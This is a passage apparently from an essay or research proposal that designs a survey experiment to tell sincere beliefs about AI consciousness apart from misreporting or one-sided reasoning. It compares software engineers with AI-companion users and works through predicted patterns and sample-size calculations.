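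Researchers could estimate v by asking people how much they would donate if scientists proved that AI systems can suffer. But people could use their answers to this question to signal too. Keeping donations secret would prevent people from signaling to others, but they could still take private pleasure in supporting their side.

A donor might also be reacting to how independently AI systems act rather than to whether they are conscious. In Pauketat and colleagues' experiments, describing an AI as autonomous increased people's moral consideration for AI, though less than describing it as sentient did.

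How people treat their own chatbots is also a poor guide to how likely they think it is that AI is conscious. In CIP's surveys, 27.6% of people said they would rely on effective emotional support from an AI even if they knew it wasn't "genuine". CIP also observes that people who are reluctant to say AI might be conscious still form emotional relationships with it. Someone might pay for an AI companion every month, and be upset to lose it, while thinking there is almost no chance it feels anything.

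Donations are more useful for predicting who would support an AI welfare law, because for that purpose it may not matter whether someone gave out of belief, caution or loyalty.

### One study that combines the methods

Each method has gaps, but combining them could distinguish the main explanations for Ana's 5%. A study could compare software engineers with regular users of AI companions, using earlier surveys to identify both groups so that nothing reminds people of their group just before they answer. In the first interview, everyone would read a definition of subjective experience, estimate the probability that some current AI system has it, and say whether they had a view before being asked.

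A month later, the study would randomly assign people to one of three versions of the same question:

- In the ordinary version, people say whether they have heard of several AI companies and whether they know anyone who thinks chatbots are conscious. They then read the question and enter a number on the next page.
- In the candor version, people rate the same companies and say how sensible they find people who think chatbots are conscious and people who dismiss the idea. They then read the question, and an honesty request appears on the next page, where they enter their number.
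- In the both-sides version, people start with the same two questions as in the ordinary version. After reading the question about AI consciousness, they write down the strongest reason they can think of for a higher number and the strongest for a lower one, then answer.

In the both-sides version, researchers ask people for reasons instead of supplying them. If they gave Ana an argument she had never heard and she changed her answer, she might simply have learned something.

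After giving their numbers, everyone would read the invented table about chatbots. A random half would learn about a reward once the table had disappeared. The four explanations predict different patterns:

| Test | Sincere, settled belief | Misreporting | Congenial inference | No settled belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question a month later | Similar answers | Similar answers while loyalty lasts | Numbers vary but still favor the camp | Numbers vary widely |
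| Candor version | Little change in the gap | Gap shrinks | Little change in the gap | No consistent change, unless the ratings suggest an answer |
| Both-sides version | Little change in the gap | Little change in the gap | Gap shrinks | Numbers vary, in no predictable direction |
| Late reward for reading the table | Little change | Fewer errors in the camp's favor | Little change, unless people guess more fairly | Little change |

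Suppose the engineers average 5% and the companion users average 30% in the ordinary version, a gap of 25 points. In the candor version they average 8% and 24%, a gap of 16. In the both-sides version they average 7% and 26%, a gap of 19. The 9-point fall in the candor version suggests that some people misreport, and the 6-point fall in the both-sides version suggests that some neglect the other side's reasons. Researchers couldn't add the two falls and conclude that 15 of the 25 points were insincere or biased, because either version might change the same people's answers. They also couldn't assume that the remaining 10 points were sincere.

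The predictions can also fail in individual cases. The honesty request might make someone think harder, and a person who has been hiding her view might use the both-sides exercise as an excuse to reveal it. Researchers could check how long people took and ask them to explain their answers. If the candor group gave different numbers from the ordinary group but took no longer and explained them the same way, misreporting would be the more likely reason for the difference.

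The survey could end with a donation decision, to test which stated probability best predicts what people do. List experiments are too imprecise to be worth including.

### How many people the study would need

To test the candor version, researchers would compare the gap between the camps in that version with the gap in the ordinary one. This involves four cells, one for each camp in each version. If every cell has n people and answers have a standard deviation of σ, the estimated change in the gap has a standard error of 2σ/√n. For an 80% chance of finding a change at the usual 5% significance level, the true change Δ must be about 2.8 times that standard error, so

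n = (5.6σ/Δ)²

When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public about existing AI systems, their answers had a standard deviation of about 24 points. Rounding this up to 25 gives n = (1.4/Δ)², where Δ is the change as a proportion (0.05 for 5 points).

| Change in the gap | People per cell | Total for two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 | 784 |
| 6 points | 545 | 2,180 |
| 5 points | 784 | 3,136 |
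| 2 points | 4,900 | 19,600 |

Five points is a reasonable target. With the both-sides version, the study would have six cells and need 4,704 people in the second interview. About 82% of people returned for Graham and Yair's second interview, so at that rate researchers would have to interview about 5,700 people in the first round.

Adjusting for each person's answer in the first interview could make the study more precise. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, researchers need only about 400 people per cell instead of 784. Graham and Yair's experiments suggest that such reductions are realistic. When they adjusted for earlier answers in the test of unasked questions, they estimated the effects on 929 Republicans about as precisely as they had estimated the effects of honesty requests on 1,737. But if most people have no settled view on AI consciousness, the correlation will be low.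 A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the required sample by only 9%, so it would be safer to plan for 784 people per cell.

Even this study could miss effects as small as the 2-point average that requests and unasked questions have had in politics. If the gap didn't shrink, researchers would need evidence that the candor version can reveal misreporting in these groups. They could ask engineers whether they have ever asked a chatbot about its feelings, then invite them to share their chat histories. Suppose the histories showed that many engineers had falsely denied asking, but fewer had done so in the candor version. That would suggest the candor version can reduce misreporting, so an unchanged gap in credences would be better evidence of sincerity. However, people who agree to share their chats may be unusually honest.

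Surveys of experts are much too small for this design. If Caviola and Saad's 67 participants formed two equal camps, each split between the two versions, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 34 points or more. The widest difference between fields in their survey was about 35 points, so the experiment could reliably detect a narrowing only if nearly all of that difference disappeared. With the 582 AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, it could reliably detect changes of about 12 points or more.

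With so few experts available, it would be better to have each of them answer both versions. If the changes in individual answers between versions had a standard deviation of about 10 points, 67 experts in two equal camps would be enough to detect a difference of about 7 points between the camps' average changes. Half of the experts would answer the candor version first, so that researchers could separate its effect from anything else that happens between the interviews. Experts who remember their first number may repeat it to seem consistent, so this design would probably underestimate how much they misreport.
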